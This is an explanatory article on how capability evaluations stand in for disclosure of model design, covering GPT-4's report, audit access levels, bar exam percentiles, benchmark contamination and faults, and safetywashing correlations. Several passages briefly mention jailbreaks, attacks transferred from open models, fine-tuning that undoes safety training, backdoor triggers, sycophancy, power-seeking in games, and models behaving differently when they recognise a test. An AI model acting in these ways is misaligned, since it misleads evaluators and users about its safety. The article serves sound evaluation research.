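# Capability evaluations as a substitute for architectural transparency in the safety assessment of language models

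## Undisclosed models and the tests offered in place of disclosure

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence system can do by scoring its outputs. For large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, these tests include exams meant for people, standard question sets (benchmarks), and agent tasks, in which the model uses software tools to reach a goal. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, but leading developers usually say much less about how they built it. People outside the company who want to know whether the model is safe must therefore rely mostly on test results.

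GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, is a well-known early case. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives extensive test results but describes the model itself in only one short paragraph. The company ran GPT-4 through simulated versions of more than thirty exams, including the American bar exam (where it claimed a score around the top tenth of test takers), many Advanced Placement papers and three levels of sommelier theory exam. It also reported poor results, including two out of five in both Advanced Placement English papers and a competitive programming rating below the fifth percentile. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 is a Transformer, the general type of design behind most large language models, and that it was trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in public and licensed data. OpenAI then adjusted the model by reinforcement learning from human feedback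 (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The company gave no further details of the architecture, model size, hardware, training computation, dataset or training method.

The GPT-4 Technical Report describes how well OpenAI could forecast the model's performance, but leaves out what outsiders would need to reproduce the forecast. OpenAI's engineers fitted a curve of the form L(C) = aC^b + c to much smaller models, where C is the computation used in training, L is the resulting error in predicting text, a and b are constants, and c is the error that no amount of computation removes. The curve accurately predicted GPT-4's final error. The published graph, however, shows computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers cannot tell how much GPT-4 took. They also cannot repeat the measurement, because the test text came from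 OpenAI's internal code.

OpenAI gave two reasons for its secrecy: competition and the safety implications of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, said that competition was the main reason and that secrecy would become important for safety once models could easily do great harm, as Kahn (2023) reported in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*. OpenAI also said it was committed to independent auditing and planned to give further technical details to additional third parties. These promises were narrow, since the third parties would advise OpenAI on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness, and OpenAI specified neither an auditor nor a level of access in its statement on auditing.

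Nature's *GPT-4 is here* (2023) reported that many researchers were frustrated. Vice's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy* collected their objections, along with Sutskever's reply that OpenAI had been "wrong" to share its work openly in its early years. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech thought the company was protecting its place in the market. Sasha Luccioni of Hugging Face, a company that provides open-source AI tools, said that as a scientist she found it hard to rely on results she could not verify or replicate. Ben Schmidt of Nomic argued that people need to know what biases a model has acquired from its training data in order to decide where it should not be used.

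In a post carried by Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus criticized Microsoft researchers' claim that GPT-4 was an early, incomplete form of artificial general intelligence. He argued that nobody could test this claim without the training data, because nobody could tell to what extent the model was handling new problems. There were already reports of contamination, meaning test questions or answers in the training data, and OpenAI had begun adding users' experiments to that data. Anna Rogers, whose argument Willison (2023) excerpted on his blog, wanted researchers to stop requiring comparisons with closed models, because others could not reproduce the results.

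Much of this criticism is about the training data. Schmidt could not have used a full description of GPT-4's layers to find out which biases the model had learned, nor could Marcus have used one to find out which questions were in its training data.

### Architecture, weights and activations

A language model produces text through a long series of arithmetic operations. The program converts the prompt into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which combines them with other stored numbers. The result is a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

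A model's architecture is the number and size of its layers and how they connect. The weights, or parameters, are the model's stored numbers. Activations are the intermediate values that the layers compute while processing an input, so they differ from prompt to prompt. According to *The now and future of ChatGPT and GPT in psychiatry*, engineers at OpenAI set the structure and settings such as the number of layers. Training does not change these, and whatever the model learns from text is stored in the weights.

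Architectural transparency means disclosing a model's design and size. For some systems, this is quite informative. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, call the untrained design a "skeleton" and give the example of X, the social media platform, which published the skeleton of its recommendation system. It showed that half of a user's content comes from accounts the user follows and half from elsewhere. A language model's layer count reveals no comparable policy. Two models with the same skeleton can behave very differently because their behavior depends heavily on their weights.

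A trained network's weights can remain opaque even to someone who knows the learning algorithm and training regime. *What is it like to be a bot?* makes this point by quoting Microsoft's study of GPT-4, which called its approach "entirely phenomenological" because it recorded the surprising things the model could do and left aside how it did them. An evaluator who knew the model's design would therefore still need a way to find out what the trained model does.

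### Capability, propensity and safety

OpenAI published an example in which an early version of GPT-4 gave an expert tester steps and a reaction scheme for making a dangerous chemical, while the version of 14 March declined the request. The model's propensity, meaning what it tends to do in given conditions, had changed, but there is reason to doubt that it had lost the capability. GPT-4 scored as well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before RLHF as after it. OpenAI also admitted that "jailbreaks", prompts that get round a model's safety training, could still produce forbidden content, even though GPT-4 responded to disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5.

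Safety depends on more than a model's architecture and test scores. It also depends on whether the model's instructions work, who is asking for them, what that person could have found in a library, and whether the company monitors for abuse and intervenes. A model's score on a chemistry test could stay the same even if all of these factors changed.

### What an evaluator is allowed to see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts evaluations by how much of the system the evaluator can access. Its categories come partly from software security, where a tester may or may not see inside the program.

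| Access | What the evaluator has | Techniques it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the evaluator's choice and the resulting outputs | Test sets; attacks written by hand; automated searches for bad inputs; attacks worked out on another model |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each next token | All of the above, and with token probabilities also attacks that those probabilities guide |
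| De facto white-box | The ability to run any process on the model, without being able to copy the weights | All of the above, and attacks that use gradients or alter activations; interpretability; fine-tuning |
| White-box | Full access to weights, activations and gradients | All of the above, and copying the model |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documentation, training data, deployment details, internal test results | Review of methods and data; tests aimed at what the developer's own tests missed |

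An attack here is an input designed to make the system fail. A gradient measures how the output would shift if each number inside the system changed slightly. An attacker can use gradients to improve a prompt step by step, whereas searching without them is closer to guesswork. The boundary between black-box and white-box testing is less sharp than the table suggests, because an attack built on an open model often works on a closed one. According to Casper and colleagues, several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 were developed this way. A black-box tester can therefore get some of the benefits of white-box methods if someone else has published a suitable model.

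Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples. A few harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training and bring back abilities that the developer had tried to suppress, so an evaluator who can fine-tune the model can look for those abilities directly.

Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a model's internal values represent. Casper and colleagues illustrate its use with sycophancy, the tendency to pander to a user's views. A black-box tester can compare the model's answers across many conversations with self-declared conservatives and liberals. A white-box tester can also train a classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model will not tailor its answers to the user's politics. However, a poor classifier might miss a distinction that the model does make, and Casper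 and colleagues call these methods imperfect.

Outside-the-box access alone does not let an evaluator query the model, but it can show what to investigate. Around 2017, Facebook's ranking formula for its news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like", which unintentionally amplified emotional content. Cen and Alur recount that the company did not detect the problem until 2019, and that the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor with the formula might have asked about the weighting much earlier. Documents can also help show what developers intended and whether they followed good practice, which cannot be judged from a model's answers.

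The training data, training method and computation that OpenAI withheld in 2023 are outside-the-box information. Architecture, which it also withheld, is a small part of that information and can be public while the weights stay private. Casper and colleagues wrote that, as far as was publicly known, voluntary outside audits of leading proprietary models up to January 2024 had used black-box access and limited documentation. Practice has changed unevenly since then.

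### Four claims about safety

People who call a test result reassuring may have quite different claims in mind. Let X be some harmful act, such as giving workable instructions for the dangerous chemical. A score might serve as evidence for any of the following:

1. The model can do X.
2. The model cannot do X.
3. In actual use, the model does X at most so often.
4. The model has no hidden disposition to do X.

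One demonstration is enough to show that a model has an ability, provided that the success is real and the model did not simply repeat an answer from its training data. Such a finding is usually a reason for concern, though it can be reassuring when the ability is protective, such as spotting a request from someone at risk of self-harm.

The claim that a model cannot do X is much more demanding, because it covers every way of asking, with any tools and extra training that a determined user might use. A low score supports it only as far as the testers seriously tried to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. Much of developers' reassurance about dangerous abilities takes this form, known as an inability argument, that the model is safe in some respect because it lacks the capability to cause the harm.

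The other two claims concern propensity. If p(x) is the probability that the model does X on input x, then a limit on how often the model does X in use is a limit on the average of p(x) over the inputs that real users send. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 produced toxic text 0.73% of the time on a public set of prompts for measuring toxic language, against 6.48% for GPT-3.5. These figures are averages over the prompts in that set, so they can be used to estimate the rates in real use only if the set resembles real use or someone knows how the two differ.

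A hidden disposition would hardly show in an average, so a model could have an excellent record over millions of ordinary conversations and still have one. To claim that a model has none is to claim that p(x) stays low even on inputs that testers are unlikely to try, such as a particular phrase that triggers behaviour absent everywhere else (a backdoor).

The amount of evidence required also depends on who carries the burden of proof. Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which a starting presumption stands until the evidence overturns it, much as in a court. A model with inconclusive scores would then be cleared for release if the auditor presumes it is safe, but held back if the auditor presumes it is dangerous. Statistics can determine how much evidence is needed once the presumption and the tolerable error rate are set, but choosing the presumption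 is a legal and political decision.

### The case for judging a model by its behaviour

Cen and Alur argue, largely by elimination, that black-box access is the least an auditor should have. The same training data could produce many different models, depending on the architecture, settings and learning algorithm. The same training procedure could too, depending on the data and the initial weights. Knowing only the architecture leaves even more possibilities. An auditor with only one of these descriptions can't tell which model resulted, and the models that fit it may differ in accuracy, fairness or robustness, a problem known as underspecification. Evidence from the trained model avoids this problem because it concerns the system people will actually use.

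They compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and then inspecting every component. The comparison is fair, and it shows the limit of the argument by elimination. That argument supports examining the trained model over reading documents about it, but it gives no reason to prefer the crash test alone to the crash test with the inspection.

Cen and Alur point to the practical advantages of queries. Queries expose fewer trade secrets and less private data than other kinds of audit, and they cost less. Auditors can run them before release and use them to test situations that have not yet arisen. The tests also work for any design. If a developer replaces its model's architecture, the same questions still apply as long as the form of input and output stays the same, whereas a method that depends on the internals may need rebuilding. This is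 a considerable advantage because designs change quickly and one regulator may have to compare the products of several companies.

A simpler argument for relying on tests is that a language model does harm through what it writes and what it does with any tools it has, so a defect in the weights that never affected any output would injure nobody. This argument does not answer every complaint about GPT-4. Luccioni also objected to the undisclosed labour and environmental impact of building it, which do not depend on what the model writes. Many questions about performance are also questions about behaviour. *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* examined how well GPT-4 could reproduce human judgements about language, and noted that the answer did not depend on the model's architecture or training. Finding out how much exposure to language such a skill requires,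 however, would mean knowing what the model was trained on.

Testers can try only a tiny fraction of the inputs a model may receive, and Casper and colleagues point out that a finite number of queries guarantees nothing about a black-box system without further assumptions. The behaviour testers see may also differ from what users get, because the test questions were in the training data, because the testers failed to draw out what the model can do, or because the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

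## What exam and benchmark scores measure

### GPT-4's bar exam result

The GPT-4 score that drew the most attention came from the Uniform Bar Examination, which many American states use to license lawyers. Half of the exam's 400 points come from multiple-choice questions, and the rest from essays and practical writing tasks. OpenAI reported 298 points for GPT-4 (other accounts give 297) and a rank around the 90th percentile. Later models have long overtaken GPT-4, but the argument about what its score meant is still instructive.

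Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to trace the source of GPT-4's reported percentile on the bar exam. OpenAI had explained how it calculated most of its exam percentiles, but not this one, and the body that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. The researchers who ran the test for OpenAI mentioned a percentile chart only in a footnote. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), the researchers compared GPT-4 with people who took the Illinois bar exam in February 2019.

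Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it once. In Illinois in February 2021, for example, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and only 284 were taking it for the first time. The middle-ranking candidate on the Illinois charts had about 264 points in February, against about 282 in July, so 298 points rank much higher in February. Martínez recalculated GPT-4's percentile against three other groups:

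| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The July figures come from an Illinois chart. Martínez had to estimate the distribution of scores for first-time takers, so he assumed a normal (bell-shaped) curve with a mean μ of 287.6, twice the official average for the multiple-choice half. He calculated the standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely the scores spread, from New York's pass rate using σ = (x − μ)/z, where x is the pass mark and z is the point on a standard bell curve with the observed share of failures below it. On the resulting curve, GPT-4 scores higher than 62% of first-time takers. About 31% of them score below 270, the most common pass mark, so GPT-4 scores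 higher than (62 − 31)/(100 − 31), or 45%, of those who pass. Martínez's abstract gives the 48th percentile, but his tables agree with the lower figure.

Daniel Martin Katz and Michael Bommarito, two of the original researchers, rejected Martínez's conclusion. They told Reuters that the 90th percentile was conservative, because they had thrown out GPT-4's high essay scores and had used results from before the pandemic, which they thought had harmed students' learning. Neither reason addresses his point about repeat takers. Both sides agreed that converting the score to a percentile is difficult without published distributions, and Martínez's figures depend on his assumptions about the curve.

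The essay score is also less certain than the multiple-choice score. Katz and his colleagues graded GPT-4's essays by comparing them with good answers published by Maryland, but the marks those answers received are unknown. They did not report using an official rubric or having training in bar exam grading. They did not grade blind at first, although independent lawyers later gave blinded samples the same marks or higher. Martínez calculated that a drop of nine points would put the essays at the 24th percentile of first-time takers. GPT-4 would still have passed comfortably, since its total was 28 points above the usual pass mark.

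On the multiple-choice half, Martínez got 75.6% correct, almost exactly the original result of 75.7%. He then varied the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% right when simply asked to answer the question, and 79.5% when given fuller instructions and several worked examples. That difference raised its rank among first-time takers from the 64th percentile to the 87th on the same questions.

### Exams made for people

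Even a correct percentile would not measure how well GPT-4 could do a lawyer's work. Martínez notes that the bar exam covers general principles that may not match the law of any one state, and that lawyers' daily work does not consist of answering multiple-choice questions. People also take the exam from memory, whereas a model trained on a huge amount of legal text is in effect taking an open-book exam.

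The exam has the first two of these faults for human candidates too, but licensing bodies can still use it because people's abilities tend to be correlated. An examiner asks a few of the thousands of possible questions and infers from the answers how the candidate would do on the rest. This inference works only if candidates who don't understand the subject would make mistakes on the chosen questions.

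Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) formalize this inference in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. For a concept such as the haiku, a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables, X is the set of all relevant texts, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation is a function f from X to {0, 1} that marks each text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The one correct interpretation is f\*. F_h is the set of all interpretations a person might have, including f\* and the various ways of misunderstanding the concept.

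A keystone set S is a smallest set of texts such that if f belongs to F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*. A person who gets every item in S right must therefore have understood the concept. Someone who believes that a haiku's middle line has eight syllables will make the same mistake every time, so one or two questions are enough to find it.

Let F_l be the set of interpretations that a language model might have. If F_l contains an f that agrees with f\* on all of S but differs from it elsewhere, a model could pass the exam and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages of Russian legend. They show that keystone questions are a valid test of models if F_l = F_h, though it would be enough for every model interpretation to be one that a person could also have.

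Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models misunderstand concepts in ways that people do not. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. They then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly by classifying examples, writing their own, and editing others to fit or not fit the concept. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme.

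The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classification and 0.40 each for generation and editing. The models misclassified about 27% of the examples, but the researchers doubled the classification error rate so that guessing would score 1.

A second experiment used no human graders. A model answered a question from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, then wrote related questions and answered them, sometimes with a deliberate error. The same model then graded those answers. The failure rate was 0.62 on the doubled scale, so about 31% of the grades did not match whether the model had meant the answer to be correct. If the model rejects an answer it had meant to be correct, for example, it made a mistake either in answering or in grading. Mancoridis and colleagues regard the rate as a lower bound because it excludes errors that the model misses in both roles.

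These results show that a good definition from a model is weaker evidence of understanding than the same definition from a student. They are less decisive about whole exams, because a serious exam has more than one question and also requires candidates to apply what they know. When the researchers added classification questions to the keystone set, performance on further questions improved only modestly. They did not measure how often people who can define a concept fail the same tasks, and relied instead on examples of mistakes that such people would not make. Their definition of understanding is also very strict, since f must match f\* everywhere, and even a poet who miscounts one syllable would fail to meet it.

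### Contamination

A model can also do well on an exam because its training data included the questions. When someone posts exam questions and answers online, a developer's software may collect the page along with billions of others. Training then makes the model better at predicting that page, including the answer that follows each question. When a tester later asks one of the questions, the model can produce the answer without working it out, so the score reflects recall as well as skill.

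Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring what Matters* that training data can undermine a benchmark result even without an exact copy of a question, if it contains a partial answer or closely related material. They add that a popular benchmark can become stale even if developers exclude its questions from the data, because they will keep whichever training techniques raise its scores.

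OpenAI checked GPT-4 for contamination and found that a minority of the exam questions had been in its training data. It scored each exam with and without those questions and reported the lower result. It left BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, out of its results because parts of it had got into the training data by mistake. OpenAI deliberately included part of the practice set for GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, in the training data, so GPT-4 had been trained on similar problems before it scored 92% on that benchmark.

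Reporting the lower score was a sensible precaution, but it only covers questions the search found. A reworded question, or a forum discussion of the answer, is harder to match than a verbatim copy. Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the search or try a stricter one without the training data.

Outsiders can test for contamination indirectly. They can write new questions of the same kind and see whether the score falls, as researchers did for GSM8K. Bean and colleagues report significant drops and consider contamination the likely reason, although new questions can also be harder than the old ones. Outsiders can also ask the model to recite the test. Success is good evidence that the model has seen it, but failure proves little, because a model may benefit from text that it cannot repeat word for word.

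In a 2026 audit, OpenAI tested whether models could recite material from SWE-bench Verified, until then a standard test of programming ability. The test consists of 500 problem reports from 12 open-source software projects, which a model has to resolve by changing the code. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI had GPT-5 question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns. Because GPT-5 had access to the solutions, another model checked that it had not revealed too much. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement. Claude Opus 4.5 also quoted a programmer's comment from the original code.

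OpenAI first suspected that models had been exposed to the benchmark when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its staff had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem report did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced the setting. OpenAI concluded that improvements on the benchmark increasingly reflected exposure to it. The published examples show exposure, but not how many points each model gained from it.

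### Faulty questions

Three software engineers reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified before its release in 2024, including the tasks that GPT-5.2 should have found almost impossible. In a later audit, at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks.

The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required an arbitrary detail. One test imported a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem report never mentioned, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for features that were not in the report. One such task came from a code change that fixed three bugs, and its tests covered all three although the report described only one.

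The 138 tasks OpenAI audited were ones a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 faulty tasks, or about 16% of the 500, and there may be more among the tasks OpenAI did not audit. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and cites its earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate.

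OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test built by Scale AI. It withdrew that advice on 8 July 2026, as The Stack reported in *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in the public set as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, a researcher made the final decision, and 200 were judged broken. In a parallel review, human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken.

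Some tests were too strict, as in SWE-bench Verified, but others were too lenient and could pass an incomplete fix. The engineers considered leniency the main fault in 9.4% of the tasks, while the agents considered it the main fault in 4.1%. The best published score had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can score only about 70% from the sound ones, so at least ten points of the top score must come from broken tasks. Lenient tests are one possible reason, and copying is another. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models took solutions from the projects' records.

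FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems that Epoch AI keeps mostly private, had a similar history. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and Epoch estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about one in 20 had errors. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released a corrected version in June, having corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original set, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

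| Benchmark | Items audited | Found faulty | Share of the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500, chosen because a model often failed them | 82 | At least 16% |
| SWE-bench Pro (public set) | All 731 screened, 286 reviewed closely | 200 (agents) or 249 (engineers) | About 30% |
| FrontierMath | All 350 | 147 | 42% |

These percentages measure slightly different things. An error that Epoch could correct may have been less damaging than a test that no legitimate solution could pass. But in both cases with an earlier published estimate, that estimate was much too low, even though experts had checked the items individually.

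Keeping a test private, as Epoch does with FrontierMath, protects it from contamination but also means that fewer people can spot its mistakes. FrontierMath is not fully private, because OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it.

OpenAI warns that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to deploy. An overly strict test makes a model look less capable than it is. On a coding leaderboard, this mainly hurts the developer's reputation, but in a test of a dangerous skill, it would be falsely reassuring. Contamination usually inflates the score, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

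### From questions to abilities

A benchmark with no faulty or leaked questions could still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists have long faced this problem with traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the property it is said to measure.

Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to look for signs of construct validity in 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. The reviewers found contested definitions especially common in tests of alignment, where a benchmark may be presented as a measure of "harmlessness" even though the term has no agreed definition. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid, and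 only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.

The choice of questions caused further problems. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks, and 38.2% reused material from earlier benchmarks or human exams. Bean and colleagues give AIME, an American mathematics competition that does not allow calculators, as an example of the problem with reuse. Its problems use numbers chosen to be easy to work with by hand, so a model's AIME score would not predict how it handles large numbers.

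The review left out tests that companies release without peer review, including some that developers rely on for safety decisions. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

One way to check validity is to compare benchmarks with each other. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, scores on several tests of mathematical reasoning should rise and fall together if the tests measure the same ability (convergent validity). The pattern should also distinguish that ability from others (discriminant validity). The simplest model of this kind writes the score of model i on benchmark j as

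s_ij = λ_j θ_i + ε_ij,

where θ_i is the model's underlying ability, λ_j is how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and ε_ij is everything else. The method has an obvious weakness if the questions from several benchmarks have leaked into the same training data, because the scores could then rise together for that reason.

A more direct check is to compare the score with performance on the real task. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) did this for SWE-bench Verified. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four people who maintain three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written code changes and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted. It didn't tell them which were which. They accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR counted a 68% acceptance rate as a perfect score.

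After that adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the automated test score. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. Some of the rejected code was merely untidy or ignored the project's conventions, while some broke something else or failed to solve the original problem.

The models had one attempt each and no feedback, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the code after a review, so METR does not conclude that they were incapable of acceptable work. It thinks that better prompting could fix many of the defects. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so later models may do better. The study found that code could pass a particular set of tests and still fall noticeably short of what a maintainer would accept.

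### What a well-run test can establish

METR thinks benchmarks are useful for comparing models, and Mancoridis and colleagues accept that scores carry over to similar questions. If a model gets 95% on a random sample of questions from an exam, it should get about 95% on another random sample from the same source. We can expect this without assuming that the model understands the subject as a person would. Bean and colleagues likewise consider GSM8K generally valid as a test of school mathematics, despite contamination, and doubt it only as a measure of logical reasoning in general.

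The amount of chance in a score is also easy to estimate. If a model gets a fraction p of n independent questions right, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For a score of 80%, this is about 1.8 percentage points with 500 questions, but about 6 points with the 43 problems left in FrontierMath's hardest tier. The formula accounts only for chance in which questions were drawn, not for faulty or leaked questions.

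A high score is good evidence that a model has the tested capability if the questions are new, the scoring is sound and the model had no access to the answers. The score supports only a narrow claim about safety, because a model that passes a medical exam has shown medical knowledge but may still give a patient dangerous advice.

Scores also depend on how the test is run. Epoch runs SWE-bench Verified without internet access and deletes the later history of each project so that models cannot look up the human solution. In February 2026, it upgraded the software models use to work on the tasks, the environment they work in, and the limits on how much text they can process. Key models performed significantly better when Epoch retested them with the new setup.

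## Whether models that score higher are safer

If more capable models tended to be safer, outsiders could treat a higher capability score as indirect evidence that a new model was less likely to do harm. Researchers can test for this pattern by giving many models both capability and safety tests and comparing the results, which doesn't require knowing how developers built the models.

The best-known comparison of this kind is in *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024). The title means presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. A developer can easily do this, even by accident, if scores on a benchmark labelled as a safety test rise with capability.

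### How the comparison works

Ren and colleagues tested 26 chat models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to the much larger Mixtral 8x22B. They began with twelve capability benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and tests of common sense and medical knowledge. They put the scores in a matrix B, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that every benchmark counted equally.

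Principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most. These weights are the first principal component, PC₁, and they give each model i a single capability score, (B · PC₁)_i. Ren and colleagues then adjusted the safety scores so that higher always meant safer, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the capability scores and the scores on each safety benchmark. Spearman's ρ compares only the order of the models. It is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

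An invented example with five models, two capability tests and two safety tests shows the calculation:

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Truthfulness | Resistance to jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | −2.0 | 35 | 80 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 0.0 | 41 | 90 |
| C | 50 | 20 | −0.5 | 44 | 70 |
| D | 60 | 30 | 0.5 | 52 | 60 |
| E | 70 | 50 | 2.0 | 60 | 50 |

The average is 50 for knowledge and 30 for mathematics, and both columns have a standard deviation of 14.14. Model A is 20 points below average on each, so both of its rescaled scores are −1.41. When there are only two tests and they are positively correlated, PC₁ always weights them equally, at 1/√2 ≈ 0.707 each. Model A's capability score is therefore 0.707 × (−1.41) + 0.707 × (−1.41) = −2.0. The five capability scores have a variance of 1.7, and the two rescaled tests have a total variance of 2, so PC₁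 explains 85% of the total.

If no two models tie, Spearman's rank correlation is ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's capability rank and its safety rank. From least to most capable, the models are A, C, B, D, E. The truthfulness ranking swaps B and C, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The jailbreak ranking, from worst to best, is E, D, C, A, B, so Σd² = 34 and ρ = 1 − 204/120 = −0.7.

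A correlation of 0.9 helps someone guess which of two models is safer, but not whether either is safe enough. The models could all be untruthful, because the correlation would stay the same if every truthfulness score fell by 20 points.

In the real data, PC₁ explained 70.8% of the variance for the chat models and 78.3% for a separate set of 27 base models, which had not received the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A single number therefore accounted for most of the differences in the models' capability scores.

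### Which safety scores rise with capability

Ren and colleagues judged whether a safety benchmark's correlation with general capability was high by comparing it with the average correlation among their twelve capability benchmarks, which was 0.675. A safety benchmark with a similar correlation is about as close to general capability as another capability test would be. They treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

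| Area | Benchmark | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human preference | MT-Bench | 0.787 | 0.798 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.621 | 0.615 |
| Ethics | ETHICS | 0.822 | 0.816 |
| | MACHIAVELLI | −0.499 | −0.316 |
| | Sycophancy | −0.668 | −0.668 |
| Bias | BBQ, ambiguous questions | −0.373 | −0.175 |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 0.285 | 0.028 |
| | Discrim-Eval | 0.332 | 0.342 |
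| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA | 0.812 | 0.831 |
| Robustness | ANLI | 0.815 | 0.861 |
| | AdvGLUE | 0.655 | 0.692 |
| | Human-written jailbreaks | −0.314 | −0.152 |
| | Automated jailbreaks (TAP) | −0.428 | −0.225 |
| Misuse | WMDP, biology | −0.875 | −0.911 |
| | WMDP, chemistry | −0.811 | −0.830 |
| | WMDP, cybersecurity | −0.860 | −0.857 |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena measure how much people like a model's answers. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public vote for the better of two anonymous replies, while MT-Bench uses a language model as the judge. Developers have used both as tests of "alignment", but people prefer competent answers, so a more capable model has an advantage even if it is no safer.

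The ethics results vary more. More capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral norms. They tended to do worse on MACHIAVELLI, which measures how much models harm others or seek power in text adventure games, though the scores differed little between models. More capable models were also more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues suggest that ethical knowledge may rise with capability while ethical behaviour does not, but they warn against assuming that any new benchmark fits this pattern without measuring it.

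The correlation between safety scores and capability can differ even within one benchmark. BBQ, a test of social bias, has ambiguous questions that do not give enough information to say which person did something, so a model that picks one may be relying on a stereotype. Scores on these questions have a correlation of −0.373 with capability. Another set of BBQ questions supplies the missing fact, and the correlation there is 0.768, presumably because these questions mostly test reading comprehension. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind and other prominent developers have nonetheless reported scores on the second set as safety results.

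ANLI and AdvGLUE test robustness to tricky or altered text, and capable models do well on them. Resistance to jailbreaks, however, tended to fall slightly as capability rose. A model that is hard to confuse may therefore be no harder to persuade to give forbidden instructions.

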